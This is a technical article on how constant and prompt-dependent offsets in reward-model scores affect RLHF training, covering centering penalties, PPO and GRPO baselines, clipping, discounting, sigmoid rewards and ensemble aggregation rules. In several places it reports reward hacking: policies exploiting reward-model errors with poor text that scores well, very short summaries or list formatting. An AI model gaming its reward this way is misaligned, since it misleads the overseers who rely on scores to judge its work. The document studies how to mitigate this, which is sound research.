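The stated reason for the option changed. Earlier documentation said only that mean-zero scores are preferable in many scenarios, while the 2026 text points out that the Bradley-Terry model is underdetermined. That text mentions only a global offset, which a post-hoc shift or a batch-level penalty could fix just as well. But the formula in Hugging Face's 2025 documentation squares the sum of the two scores in each pair, so the option also acts on offsets that vary by prompt.

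Among other libraries, Swift uses the same formula with a default coefficient of 0, and EasyDeL sets its coefficient to 0.1. The table shows these values and the gap each would produce in the example of the model that sees only detail, where the gap without a penalty is 1. The gap for EasyDeL is based on the assumption that it uses the same formula.

| Source | Coefficient | Gap in the detail example |
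|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* | 0.001 | 0.96 |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| TRL, recommended value | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| EasyDeL, default | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| TRL and Swift, default | none | 1.00 |

The example exaggerates the effect for a large network, but a tenfold difference between two libraries' suggested values is still worth checking before moving a training recipe between them.

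Each training example in TRL's trainer consists of one preferred and one rejected response. Developers who split longer rankings into such pairs will also get the shrinkage that comes with K above 2, because the trainer treats each pair separately.

During training, TRL records the average, lowest and highest scores, and the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses. The average score shows whether the penalty has removed the global offset, but not whether the prompt offsets are small, because large positive and negative pair sums can average to zero. To check the prompt offsets, a developer has to compute the pair sum for each prompt in a held-out set and see how widely the sums vary.

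## Does the offset matter when a policy is trained with a KL penalty?

An offset does not change which policy is best under the KL-regularized objective, even if it varies between prompts, but it can make that policy harder to find. However, an offset does change the best policy if a developer clips the scores, mixes them with fixed penalties, discounts them or passes them through a nonlinear function.

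### The best policy

For a single prompt x, the objective for a policy π is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

To find its maximum, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, folds the scores into the reference policy. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The normalizer Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

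J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Adding a prompt offset C(x) to every score multiplies both π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

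Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and β = 1. Then Z = 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.859, and the best policy chooses the first response with probability 0.5e/1.859 = 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269. Adding 10 to both scores multiplies Z by e^10, to about 40,950, but leaves both probabilities unchanged.

The offset preserves the ranking of all policies by J, not just which one is optimal, because each policy's probabilities for a prompt sum to one and so the offset raises every policy's J by exactly C(x). This includes the policies that a training run passes through and those that a network of limited size can represent. The offset doesn't affect best-of-n selection either.

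Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, reach the same conclusion for training that limits the distance from the reference policy instead of penalizing it. Training can only move probability between responses to the same prompt, so a constant shared by those responses drops out. They also trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on RewardBench, on a scale from 1 to 20. For reasoning prompts, the median variance across the ten models was 4.44 for the preferred response's score, but only 0.01 for the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. Nearly all of that disagreement would not affect a policy choosing between those two responses. For chat prompts, the medians were 3.81 and 1.38, so the models disagreed substantially about the difference too.

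OpenAI's shift of the InstructGPT reward model's scores therefore could not have changed the best policy, so any benefit had to come from its effect on the process of finding that policy.

### The training run

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by sampling responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, each sampled response contributes r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x), where ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the response more likely. An offset adds, on average,

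C(x) Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = C(x) ∇Σ_y π(y|x) = C(x) ∇1 = 0.

The offset changes individual updates but not their average. In the two-response example, the policy needs only one parameter, the log odds of choosing the better response. At equal odds, ∇log π is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. With scores of 1 and 0, a single sample gives an update of 0.5 or 0, which averages 0.25. With scores of 11 and 10, it gives 5.5 or −5, which also averages 0.25. The standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 5.25, so training would need 441 times as many samples to estimate the average update equally well.

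The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical score for responses to the prompt. In the example, subtracting the average of 10.5 makes the update exactly 0.25 for either response. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the baseline that minimizes the variance for a given prompt, and adding a constant to all the scores raises that baseline by the same amount. GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline, which removes any prompt offset exactly. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) removes the offset before PPO begins, by generating several responses to each prompt with the supervised model and subtracting their average score.

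PPO normally learns its baseline with a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. Until the value model has learned the offset, the offset affects the updates. Suppose scores average 10 and the value model starts by predicting 0 everywhere. With the settings in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, PPO passes that error of 10 back through the response and shrinks it by 5 percent per token. A token that ends the response gets 10 points of credit from the offset alone, while a token followed by 20 more gets 3.6. Training therefore favors short responses at first.

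Many developers initialize the value model as a copy of the reward model, so that it starts with the same offset. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes PPO experiments with this setup as "quite robust" to reward models with very different output ranges. The copy is still a poor predictor at first. In one example from the N+ paper, a reward model gave a finished summary 0.65 but gave most of the earlier tokens shown between −4 and −7, because it was trained only on the final token's score. A post-hoc shift before copying changes all these scores by the same amount, so the gap between the final token and the earlier ones stays the same.

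The offset also stops canceling on average when the sampled responses come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained. This is common in large systems, where separate software generates the responses, sometimes with outdated weights. Developers correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, and they often cap the ratio so that a few samples can't dominate the update. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that with such a cap, adding a constant to the rewards changes the average update.

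Suppose the older policy chose the better response with probability 0.2 and the current one chooses it with probability 0.5. The ratios are 2.5 for the better response and 0.625 for the worse one. If the scores are 1 and 0, capping the ratios at 2 lowers the average update from 0.25 to 0.2. Adding 10 to both scores changes the capped average to −0.3, so training makes the better response less likely. Subtracting the group's average score before weighting removes the offset here too, although Han and Hu show that capping each token's ratio generally leaves another bias.

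### Clipped scores

Clipping lowers scores above an upper bound to that bound and raises scores below a lower bound to that bound. Developers use it to keep a few extreme scores from dominating training. With bounds of −5 and 5, scores of 1 and 0 don't change, but adding an offset of 10 makes them 11 and 10, and clipping turns both into 5. The best policy in the two-response example then goes back to choosing each response half the time. A smaller offset can weaken a preference without erasing it. An offset of 4.5 makes the scores 5.5 and 4.5, which clipping reduces to 5 and 4.5, and the best policy chooses the better response with probability 0.622 instead of 0.731.

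Real offsets are large enough to make clipping uneven. In the N+ paper, the largest reward models' scores ran from −3.0 to 11.75, averaged over four seeds. Clipping them to between −5 and 5 would leave the low scores unchanged but reduce many of the high ones to 5, and a policy moves toward high scores during training. Subtracting the mean of 4.78 first would give a range of about −7.8 to 7.0, so clipping would affect both ends about equally.

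*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes normalizing the scores, which removes the global offset, and then clipping them. It recommends loose bounds because the best ones are hard to find in a limited number of trials. Per-prompt offsets remain, so the same bounds can still erase preferences between responses on one prompt and have no effect on another.

### Fixed scores for unfinished responses

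Developers usually cap the length of responses, and a policy sometimes reaches the cap before finishing. Lambert notes that reward models give unpredictable scores to such responses and recommends replacing the score with a penalty. The N+ paper uses a fixed penalty of −1, as OpenAI's 2019 code did. The −1 stays the same when the reward model's offset changes, so the offset determines how harsh the penalty is.

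Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses: a good one that scores 1, a weaker one that scores 0, and an unfinished one that gets a fixed score of −1. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the reward model's scores were all 3 points higher, the unfinished response's probability would fall to 0.005. If they were all 3 points lower, the finished responses would score −2 and −3, and the best policy would choose the unfinished one with probability 0.665.

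Centering doesn't rule out this problem, because zero may be well above the policy's initial scores. In the N+ paper's examples about the friend and the television, the supervised model's summaries scored −3.42 and −3.99, so an unfinished summary given −1 would have scored higher than both. The trained policies still learned to end their summaries, probably because the supervised model already did so almost every time and PPO training included few unfinished ones.

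Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes a TRL setting that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward model's score for an unfinished response instead of replacing the score. A global offset then cancels because it affects finished and unfinished responses alike. But training again relies on the reward model's scores for unfinished responses. The N+ paper found that scores at tokens other than the final one were almost always negative, so the effective penalty could be much larger than the nominal 1.

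### Discounting

A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. When the return is computed at the start of a response, a score that arrives L tokens later is multiplied by γ^L. The N+ paper used γ = 1, which means no discounting. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used γ = 0.999 for its PPO experiments.

With γ = 0.999, a score loses about 10 percent of its value over 100 tokens and 39 percent over 500. Discounting therefore shrinks a positive offset more for long responses, which favors short ones. A negative offset favors long responses, because delay makes a negative score less bad. Suppose a 500-token response is better than a 100-token one by one point:

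| Offset | Scores (long, short) | Discounted scores (long, short) | Higher after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9, −10 | −5.46, −9.05 | Long |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.61, 0 | Long |
| 10 | 11, 10 | 6.67, 9.05 | Short |

An offset of just over 2 is enough to reverse the order. A value model doesn't correct this, because it learns to predict the discounted rewards, and the short response still does better than the prediction.

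### Log-sigmoid rewards

Developers sometimes pass the scores through a curve that flattens out, so the policy gains little from raising an already high score. This is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. The curve's slope depends on where a score lies, so an offset changes how much a given score difference counts.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a curve from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want a policy that samples responses in proportion to

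π_ref(y|x) × P(y is good | x)^(1/β).

The best policy under the KL-regularized objective is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The two match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that reward is

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score.

Well below the reference score, this function rises almost one point for every point of r. Its slope is 0.5 at the reference score and 0.05 three points above it. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on the raw scores would multiply the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about ten, compared with the reference policy. Training on the transformed scores would multiply it by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't tell two such responses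 apart reliably, so the smaller change seems safer.

The response's score and the reference score contain the same prompt offset, which cancels in r − r_ref. Without the subtraction, the offset would move the scores along the curve. The table shows how the offset changes the best policy when β = 1 and two equally likely responses have scores of 1 and 0 before the offset. It also includes the plain sigmoid, σ(r), which Fu and colleagues use in centered form.

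| Reward used in training | Offset −10 | Offset 0 | Offset 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Score clipped to between −5 and 5 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| Log-sigmoid of the score | 0.731 | 0.594 | 0.500 |
| Log-sigmoid, centered on the worse response | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| Sigmoid of the score | 0.500 | 0.558 | 0.500 |
| Sigmoid, centered on the worse response | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.558 |

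*Probability that the best policy gives the better response.*

Wang and colleagues tested their reward on Anthropic's public preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty. At every distance from the reference policy, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates than those trained on the raw scores, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. They also relied less on known shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

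They then tested each half of the method alone on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid did not change performance, as the theory predicts for an offset. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction gave worse results than training on raw scores. Of these studies, this is the most direct test of the offset's role in policy training, but it covers only one task and one small policy model.

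### Sigmoid rewards

Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid itself instead of its logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward, samples M responses to each prompt from the supervised model and gives a new response the reward

(1/M) Σ_m σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m)).

This is the average probability, according to the reward model, that a judge would prefer the new response to one of the samples. A policy that starts from the supervised model has centered scores close to zero at first. Learning is fastest there because the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. At a score of 4.78, the average for the largest models in the N+ paper, the slope is 0.008, so applying the sigmoid without centering would make the training signal for such a model about thirty times weaker.

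The paper explains why bounded rewards stabilize the value model with a theorem that limits the variance of the total discounted reward to 1/(1 − γ)², provided that each token's reward stays between −1 and 1. At the paper's setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is a million, which is far too loose to explain the stability. A simpler and better argument is that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, however the reward model's scores are distributed.

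For the main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with the supervised model's. The win rates below adjust for length, and a policy as good as the supervised model would get 50 percent.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10 |
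| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.00 |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 66.98 |
| Log-sigmoid, centered on the 85th percentile of reference scores | 47.56 |
| Sigmoid, centered on ten sampled responses | 70.81 |

The second row is the closest to ordinary centering, and it did no better than the raw scores. Both policies produced poorly written text that scored well. Subtracting a mean leaves score differences unchanged, so a policy gains just as much by exploiting the reward model. The KL penalty in these runs was weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. In a separate comparison, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so the near-zero results don't mean that raw scores always fail.

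Centering did matter for the curved rewards, giving both the sigmoid and a similar function, tanh, higher win rates. Centering with one sampled reference response per prompt worked about as well as with ten, and the uncentered sigmoid did substantially worse than either.

The benefits of the sigmoid reward were less consistent in later tests on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With PPO, training on raw scores collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but not for Qwen3-4B-Base. With GRPO, Llama3.1-8B reached a final win rate of about 0.62 with the sigmoid reward and 0.52 with raw scores, while Qwen3-4B-Base reached 0.81 with the sigmoid reward and 0.84 with raw scores. The effect may be smaller with GRPO because it has no value model to destabilize.

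### Choosing the reference score

A developer who trains on raw scores can subtract any reference score without changing the best policy. But with a curved reward, the reference score is a hyperparameter that affects what the policy learns. In the earlier example, the two responses have scores of 1 and 0. With the log-sigmoid and a reference score of −3, both lie on the flat part of the curve, and the best policy chooses the better one with probability 0.508. This probability rises to 0.594 with a reference score of 0 and to 0.715 with a reference score of 3, close to the 0.731 for raw scores.

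The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so a reference that is too high weakens the training signal, which doesn't happen with the log-sigmoid. The probability is 0.507 with a reference of −3, 0.558 with 0 and 0.518 with 3. If the reference responses were far better than anything the policy can write, a sigmoid reward would give it little to learn from, while a log-sigmoid reward would still push it to improve. Sampling the references from the starting policy avoids this problem.

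Fu and colleagues centered the log-sigmoid on the 85th percentile of the reference scores but the sigmoid on ordinary samples, which complicates the comparison between the two curves. The higher reference keeps the log-sigmoid steep up to higher scores, so some of the gap between 47.56 and 70.81 percent may come from the reference rather than the curve.

They also provide some evidence about where a curve should flatten. The reward model's predicted probability of beating the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments well up to about 0.8 and less well above that. That probability corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference. The turning point could be different with another reward model or another kind of reference response. They found that a fixed ceiling on the raw score, such as 5, also reduced reward hacking. However, a developer couldn't use the same ceiling with a reward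 model whose average score is already 5.

Wang and colleagues advise choosing a reference that is good, that the policy can reach, and near which the reward model's scores are still meaningful. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for each prompt. To make that estimate, they generated 64 responses per prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. When they trained for both goals by adding the two transformed scores, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. A lower reference makes a reward flatten out sooner, so the policy then gains relatively more by improving on the other goal. The two reference scores therefore set the balance between the goals, as weights do in an ordinary sum.

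## Why do ensembles need a common zero?

An ensemble needs a common zero whenever its aggregation rule compares members' scores with each other, as the median, the minimum and the mean minus standard deviation do. Under these rules, offsets in the members' scores can reverse the ranking of two responses. Offsets never change which response to a prompt ranks highest under the mean, because it doesn't compare members. Centering every member's scores on a shared anchor removes the effect of offsets, but the choice of anchor can then affect the ranking.

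### Offsets under each aggregation rule

Let r_m(x, y) be the score from member m and C_m(x) that member's prompt offset, including any global offset. For an ensemble of M members, the mean is

(1/M) Σ_m [r_m(x, y) + C_m(x)] = r̄(x, y) + C̄(x),

where r̄ and C̄ are averages over the members. The offsets merge into a single prompt offset, C̄(x), which leaves both best-of-n selection and the best policy under the KL-regularized objective unchanged.

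The other rules still work when all members share an offset. Adding 5 to every score adds 5 to the median and the minimum and doesn't affect the standard deviation. Offsets that differ between members cause problems, and separately trained reward models usually have different offsets. Across Banerjee and colleagues' ten models, the standard deviation on a typical reasoning prompt was about 2.1 for the preferred answer's score but only about 0.1 for its margin over the rejected answer's score.

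Suppose three reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 1 from model 1, 2 from model 2 and −3 from model 3, and response B gets 0 from all three. Models 1 and 2 score A higher, and model 3 scores B higher by a wider margin. The table shows the effect of shifting one model's scores for both responses by 10 points, which does not change any model's ranking of the two.

| Aggregation rule | No offset (A, B) | Model 3 raised by 10 (A, B) | Model 1 lowered by 10 (A, B) |
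|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0, 0 | 3.33, 3.33 | −3.33, −3.33 |
| Median | **1**, 0 | **2**, 0 | −3, **0** |
| Minimum | −3, **0** | **1**, 0 | **−9**, −10 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −2.16, **0** | **0.71**, −1.38 | **−7.83**, −8.05 |

*The higher score in each pair is in bold. The standard deviation here divides by the number of models, not by one less.*

The mean gives a tie in every column. Raising model 3's scores reverses the ranking under the minimum and under the mean minus standard deviation. Lowering model 1's scores reverses the ranking under all three rules other than the mean.

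The minimum for each response is the lowest score any model gives it. At first, model 3 gives response A its lowest score, so the minimum reflects model 3's low score for A. After the 10-point increase, model 3 no longer gives either response its lowest score, so it has no effect on the minimum. Lowering model 1 by 10 also makes the minimum higher for A than for the other response, because model 1 then gives both responses their lowest scores and scores A higher. With a large enough gap between offsets, a minimum over any number of models reduces to a single reward model but takes several times the compute. The median can similarly reduce to the model whose offset lies in the middle.

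These reversals also affect policy training. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β = 1, the best policy under the minimum chooses A with probability 0.047 before model 3's scores go up and 0.731 afterwards.

Offsets can't override a unanimous preference when an ensemble combines scores by minimum or median. If every model scores A at least one point above B, the minimum and the median for A are also at least one point higher, whatever the offsets. Mean minus standard deviation can reverse a unanimous preference. If three models score A at 1, 1 and 10 and all score B at 0, A has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4.24, so its combined score is −0.24, below B's 0.

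### How offsets change the spread

Rules that penalize disagreement assume that the spread of the scores measures how unsure the ensemble is about a response. Offsets add to the spread in two ways. With c_m for the offset of model m, the variance across models is

Var(r_m + c_m) = Var(r_m) + Var(c_m) + 2 Cov(r_m, c_m).

The variance of the offsets, Var(c_m), is the same for every response to the prompt, but the covariance differs between responses because it depends on whether the models that rate a response highly, apart from their offsets, have high or low offsets.

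In the example, raising model 3 by 10 gives the offsets a variance of 22.22. Their covariance with the scores is −10 for A and 0 for B, so the variance for A becomes 4.67 + 22.22 − 20 = 6.89, and the variance for B becomes 22.22. Model 3 had scored A 4 and 5 points below the other two models, so about half of the 10-point increase only closes that gap, and the variance for A rises by 2.22. The three models had given B identical scores, so the whole increase creates disagreement.

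An offset can even make a model's approval count against a response. When one model raises its score for a response by a small amount, the mean rises, but the standard deviation may rise too. The derivative of the mean minus standard deviation with respect to that model's score s_k is

(1/M) [1 − (s_k − s̄)/SD],

where s̄ is the ensemble mean and SD the standard deviation. This is negative whenever the model's score is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In an ensemble of five where one model has a very large positive offset, that model's scores are about two standard deviations above the mean. Each extra point from it lowers the combined score by about 0.2. With a very large negative offset, each extra point from it adds about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for each of the other four models.

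Offsets can do only limited damage under mean minus standard deviation. The standard deviations for two responses can differ by at most the standard deviation of the models' score differences between them, which offsets don't change. For Banerjee and colleagues' typical reasoning prompt, that limit is about 0.1 points, so offsets could reverse only very close decisions.

A penalty on the variance has no such limit. In the example, the variance for A starts 4.67 above the variance for B. Raising model 3 by 10 puts it 15.33 below, and raising model 3 by 100 puts it 195.33 below. The gap between the standard deviations goes from 2.16 to −2.09 and then only to −2.12. Developers who subtract a variance instead of a standard deviation therefore have more reason to give their models a common zero first.

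### A common anchor is still a choice

For each prompt, developers can remove the offsets by choosing one anchor and subtracting each model's score for it from all of that model's scores. The ensemble's output then no longer depends on each model's zero point, but it does depend on the anchor. The next table shows the original example with three different anchors.

| Score set to zero in every model | Scores of A | Scores of B | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
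|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response B | 1, 2, −3 | 0, 0, 0 | A | B | B |
| Response A | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −2, 3 | A | A | A |
| Midpoint of A and B | 0.5, 1, −1.5 | −0.5, −1, 1.5 | A | B | Tie |

*The last three columns show which response each rule ranks higher.*

When the ensemble takes the minimum score, the anchor beats any response that even one model scores below it. If the models disagree about whether A or B is better, whichever response is the anchor wins. This caution may be what a developer wants if the anchor is a known safe answer, but it makes little sense if the anchor is an arbitrary sample.

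The median picks A in all three rows because two of the three models prefer A. With an odd number of models, the median picks the response that most models prefer whenever the anchor is one of the two responses or their midpoint. With a different anchor, it can pick the other response. For example, if a third response got 10 from model 1 and 0 from the other two, anchoring on it would lower model 1's scores by 10, and the median would pick B, as in the first table.

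When each model's zero is at the midpoint of its two scores, its score for A is the negative of its score for B. The two sets of scores therefore have the same standard deviation, 1.08, and the penalty lowers both responses equally. However strongly the models disagree, subtracting the standard deviation ranks a pair centered this way exactly as the mean does. Taking the minimum can still change the ranking, because it compares the strongest preference on each side. Here it favors B, because model 3 prefers B by 3 points, while model 2 prefers A by 2.

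The centering penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues pushes every model toward this midpoint on its training pairs. If the penalty worked perfectly, mean minus standard deviation would be equivalent to the mean on those pairs. The rule could still matter in best-of-n selection, which compares many responses, few of them with exactly opposite scores.

Centering on the average of all the sampled responses avoids singling one out, but it makes the choice between two responses depend on the rest of the sample. Suppose a third response, Z, gets 0 from models 1 and 2 and −9 from model 3. No model scores Z above B, so only A or B could reasonably win. Including Z lowers model 3's average from −1.5 to −4, which raises all of that model's centered scores. The minimum centered score is now 0.67 for A and −0.67 for B, so A wins, whereas B won when the average covered only A and B.

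Statisticians face the same dependence when they report standard errors for Bradley-Terry scores. They need a constraint to fix the zero, such as setting one competitor's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. With two competitors, A and B, if they fix B at zero, B has no standard error and A has the full standard error of the difference. If they make the two scores sum to zero, each has half the standard error of the difference. The standard error of the difference is the same under both constraints.

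Of these constraints, requiring the scores to sum to zero gives the smallest total variance, because a set of numbers has the smallest sum of squared deviations around its own average. In the example, the variances for A and B add up to 4.67 with either response as the anchor and to 2.33 with the midpoint. The smaller total makes the midpoint a useful convention for reporting individual scores, but no better for choosing a response, since the difference between the two scores varies across models by the same amount in every case.

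The spread of anchored scores therefore measures disagreement about how much better or worse a response is than the anchor. It also grows with distance from the anchor if the models' scales differ. Suppose two models rank all responses identically, but one model's scores are twice the other's. If a response scores 3 points above the anchor on one model and 6 on the other, the standard deviation is 1.5, while a response equal to the anchor has a standard deviation of 0. The penalty is then larger for the better response, despite the identical rankings.

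Some methods replace the ensemble with a set of reward functions that fit the preference data, and train the policy against the worst of them. Eisenstein and colleagues cite Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) as an example. A set containing every shifted version of a reward function has no lowest score, so the worst case is meaningless without a reference. Subtracting the score of a reference response solves this. The reference then scores zero under every reward function, so it has no uncertainty, like response B in the first row of the anchor table.

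Neither of the usual centering methods guarantees a common zero for every prompt. A post-hoc shift leaves offsets that vary by prompt, and a centering penalty may not generalize to new prompts.

### Ensembles of five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles reduce reward hacking and whether it matters how the members differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five models with different pretraining seeds, while a fine-tune ensemble combines five that share a pretraining seed and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

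The table gives results for TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task, with the largest reward models (3 billion parameters). Each ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger T5 reward model then compared that summary with an ordinary one from the supervised model.

| Ensemble | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining seeds | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
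| Same pretraining seed | 87.3 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

*Win rate against the supervised model, in percent. Single reward models averaged 85.3.*

Since offsets cancel in the mean, they can't explain why pretrain ensembles beat fine-tune ensembles in the first column, or why both beat single models. The advantage more likely comes from averaging out errors that the models don't share. Two single models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary out of 16 for 40 percent of posts, compared with 57 percent for models that shared a pretraining seed. Offsets don't affect these figures either, because each model's pick depends only on its own scores.

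Offsets could matter in the differences between columns, which are small. The mean leads the minimum by 1.7 points for pretrain ensembles and 0.5 for fine-tune ensembles. The mean also had the highest win rate on dialogue, at 81.6 percent against 79.2 for the minimum in the largest pretrain ensembles. The cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest reward models on TL;DR, where the pretrain ensembles scored 73.1 percent with mean minus standard deviation, 72.7 with the minimum and 72.1 with the mean. The researchers suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for these smaller models.

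No rule was best on both tasks for policies trained with PPO. With the weakest KL penalty and the largest pretrain ensembles, the evaluating reward model gave TL;DR policies average scores of 2.43 for the median, 2.40 for mean minus standard deviation and 2.37 for the mean. On dialogue, the averages were 2.69 for mean minus standard deviation, 2.65 for the mean and 2.61 for the median. Policies trained on single reward models averaged 1.73 on TL;DR and 2.25 on dialogue.

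None of these experiments, including those in the appendices, compares preference-trained ensembles with and without the centering penalty. The mathematical case for the penalty is sound, but the results don't show how much worse the median and minimum would have done without it. They also don't show whether the mean outperformed them because caution was unhelpful or because some offsets remained.

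The paper's other summarization task can't fill this gap because its reward models learned from labels on individual summaries. Those labels fix the zero, so the models needed no penalty. The models measured factual consistency, and every policy found the same easy way to score well by writing very short summaries. The researchers suspect that this, rather than the lack of a common zero, is why ensembles brought only small gains on that task.

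A common zero also can't correct errors that all the models share. About 8 percent of the answers in the dialogue preference data contained lists. After training against a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. The ensemble's members all gave lists high scores, so the spread of their scores didn't reveal the error.

### Ensembles without a described alignment step

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes no step that aligns the zeros or scales of its reward models. The five models in each ensemble shared the same training data and differed only in the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the examples. The paper compares three rules for combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The variance penalty is the most sensitive to offsets between models. The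 instructions for the paper's code, *llm_optimization*, list options for choosing a rule and setting λ, but none for normalizing the scores.

They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as a cheap stand-in for human judges of real quality. It labeled the training pairs for the smaller reward models and later scored the policies. In some runs they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

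The two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, worked well in this setup. In best-of-n selection with noisy labels and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold score as n grew, but selecting by either cautious rule did not. With PPO, both rules prevented such a decline when combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also reduced performance considerably.

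The next figures come from PPO runs with noisy labels and the smallest reward models (7 million parameters). They are the share of prompts on which the gold model rated a policy trained on the ensemble higher than one trained on a single member.

| Aggregation rule | Win rate against single reward models (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 50.8 ± 3.4 |
| Minimum | 57.9 ± 3.7 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 59.0 ± 3.7 |

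*The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five single models.*

If one model's offset had been far below the others, the minimum would have behaved like that model alone, with an expected win rate of about 50 percent. The actual win rate of 57.9 percent suggests that the offsets were not that extreme, but only weakly, because the lowest-scoring model could have been one of the better ones by chance. The five models were trained from the same language model on the same data, which may have kept their offsets closer together than in ensembles with more varied members.

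Moderate offsets could still have influenced the variance penalty. Once a model scores more than 1/(2λ) points above the ensemble mean, raising its score further lowers the combined score. At λ = 0.5, which the researchers preferred for best-of-n selection, this threshold is only 1 point. They found that performance changed little over a range of λ values, but they didn't vary the offsets.

With noisy labels, the ensemble's variance during PPO grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20 percent under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. A global offset for each model would add the same Var(c_m) throughout training, so the growth must have come from changes in how the models judged the responses, from the covariance term, or from different offsets on different prompts. The results support penalizing disagreement, but they can't show whether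 centering would have improved the penalty.

### Using the spread to choose training data

The spread of an ensemble's scores can also guide which responses to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used it to build preference datasets with fewer labels. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble scored them, and a selection method picked two for a judge to compare. The ensemble then trained on the new labels before the next round.

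The ensemble consisted of 20 small neural networks, or heads, that all took the same internal representation from a frozen reward model as input. For each response, the ensemble's mean score r and standard deviation σ gave lower and upper bounds of r − βσ and r + βσ. Here β sets the width of the interval and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

Melikidze and colleagues added the squared sum of each pair's scores to every head's loss, with a coefficient of 0.01, to keep arbitrary offsets between heads from inflating the ensemble's variance.

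Suppose one head in a two-head ensemble scores two responses 1 and 0, and the other scores them 11 and 10. Both heads give the first response a 0.731 chance of winning. But each response's scores have a standard deviation of 7.07 (dividing by one less than the number of heads), so with β = 1 the bounds allow a score difference from −13.1 to 15.1. The implied preference probability then ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. After centering, both heads score the responses 0.5 and −0.5, and the range shrinks to a single value, 0.731.

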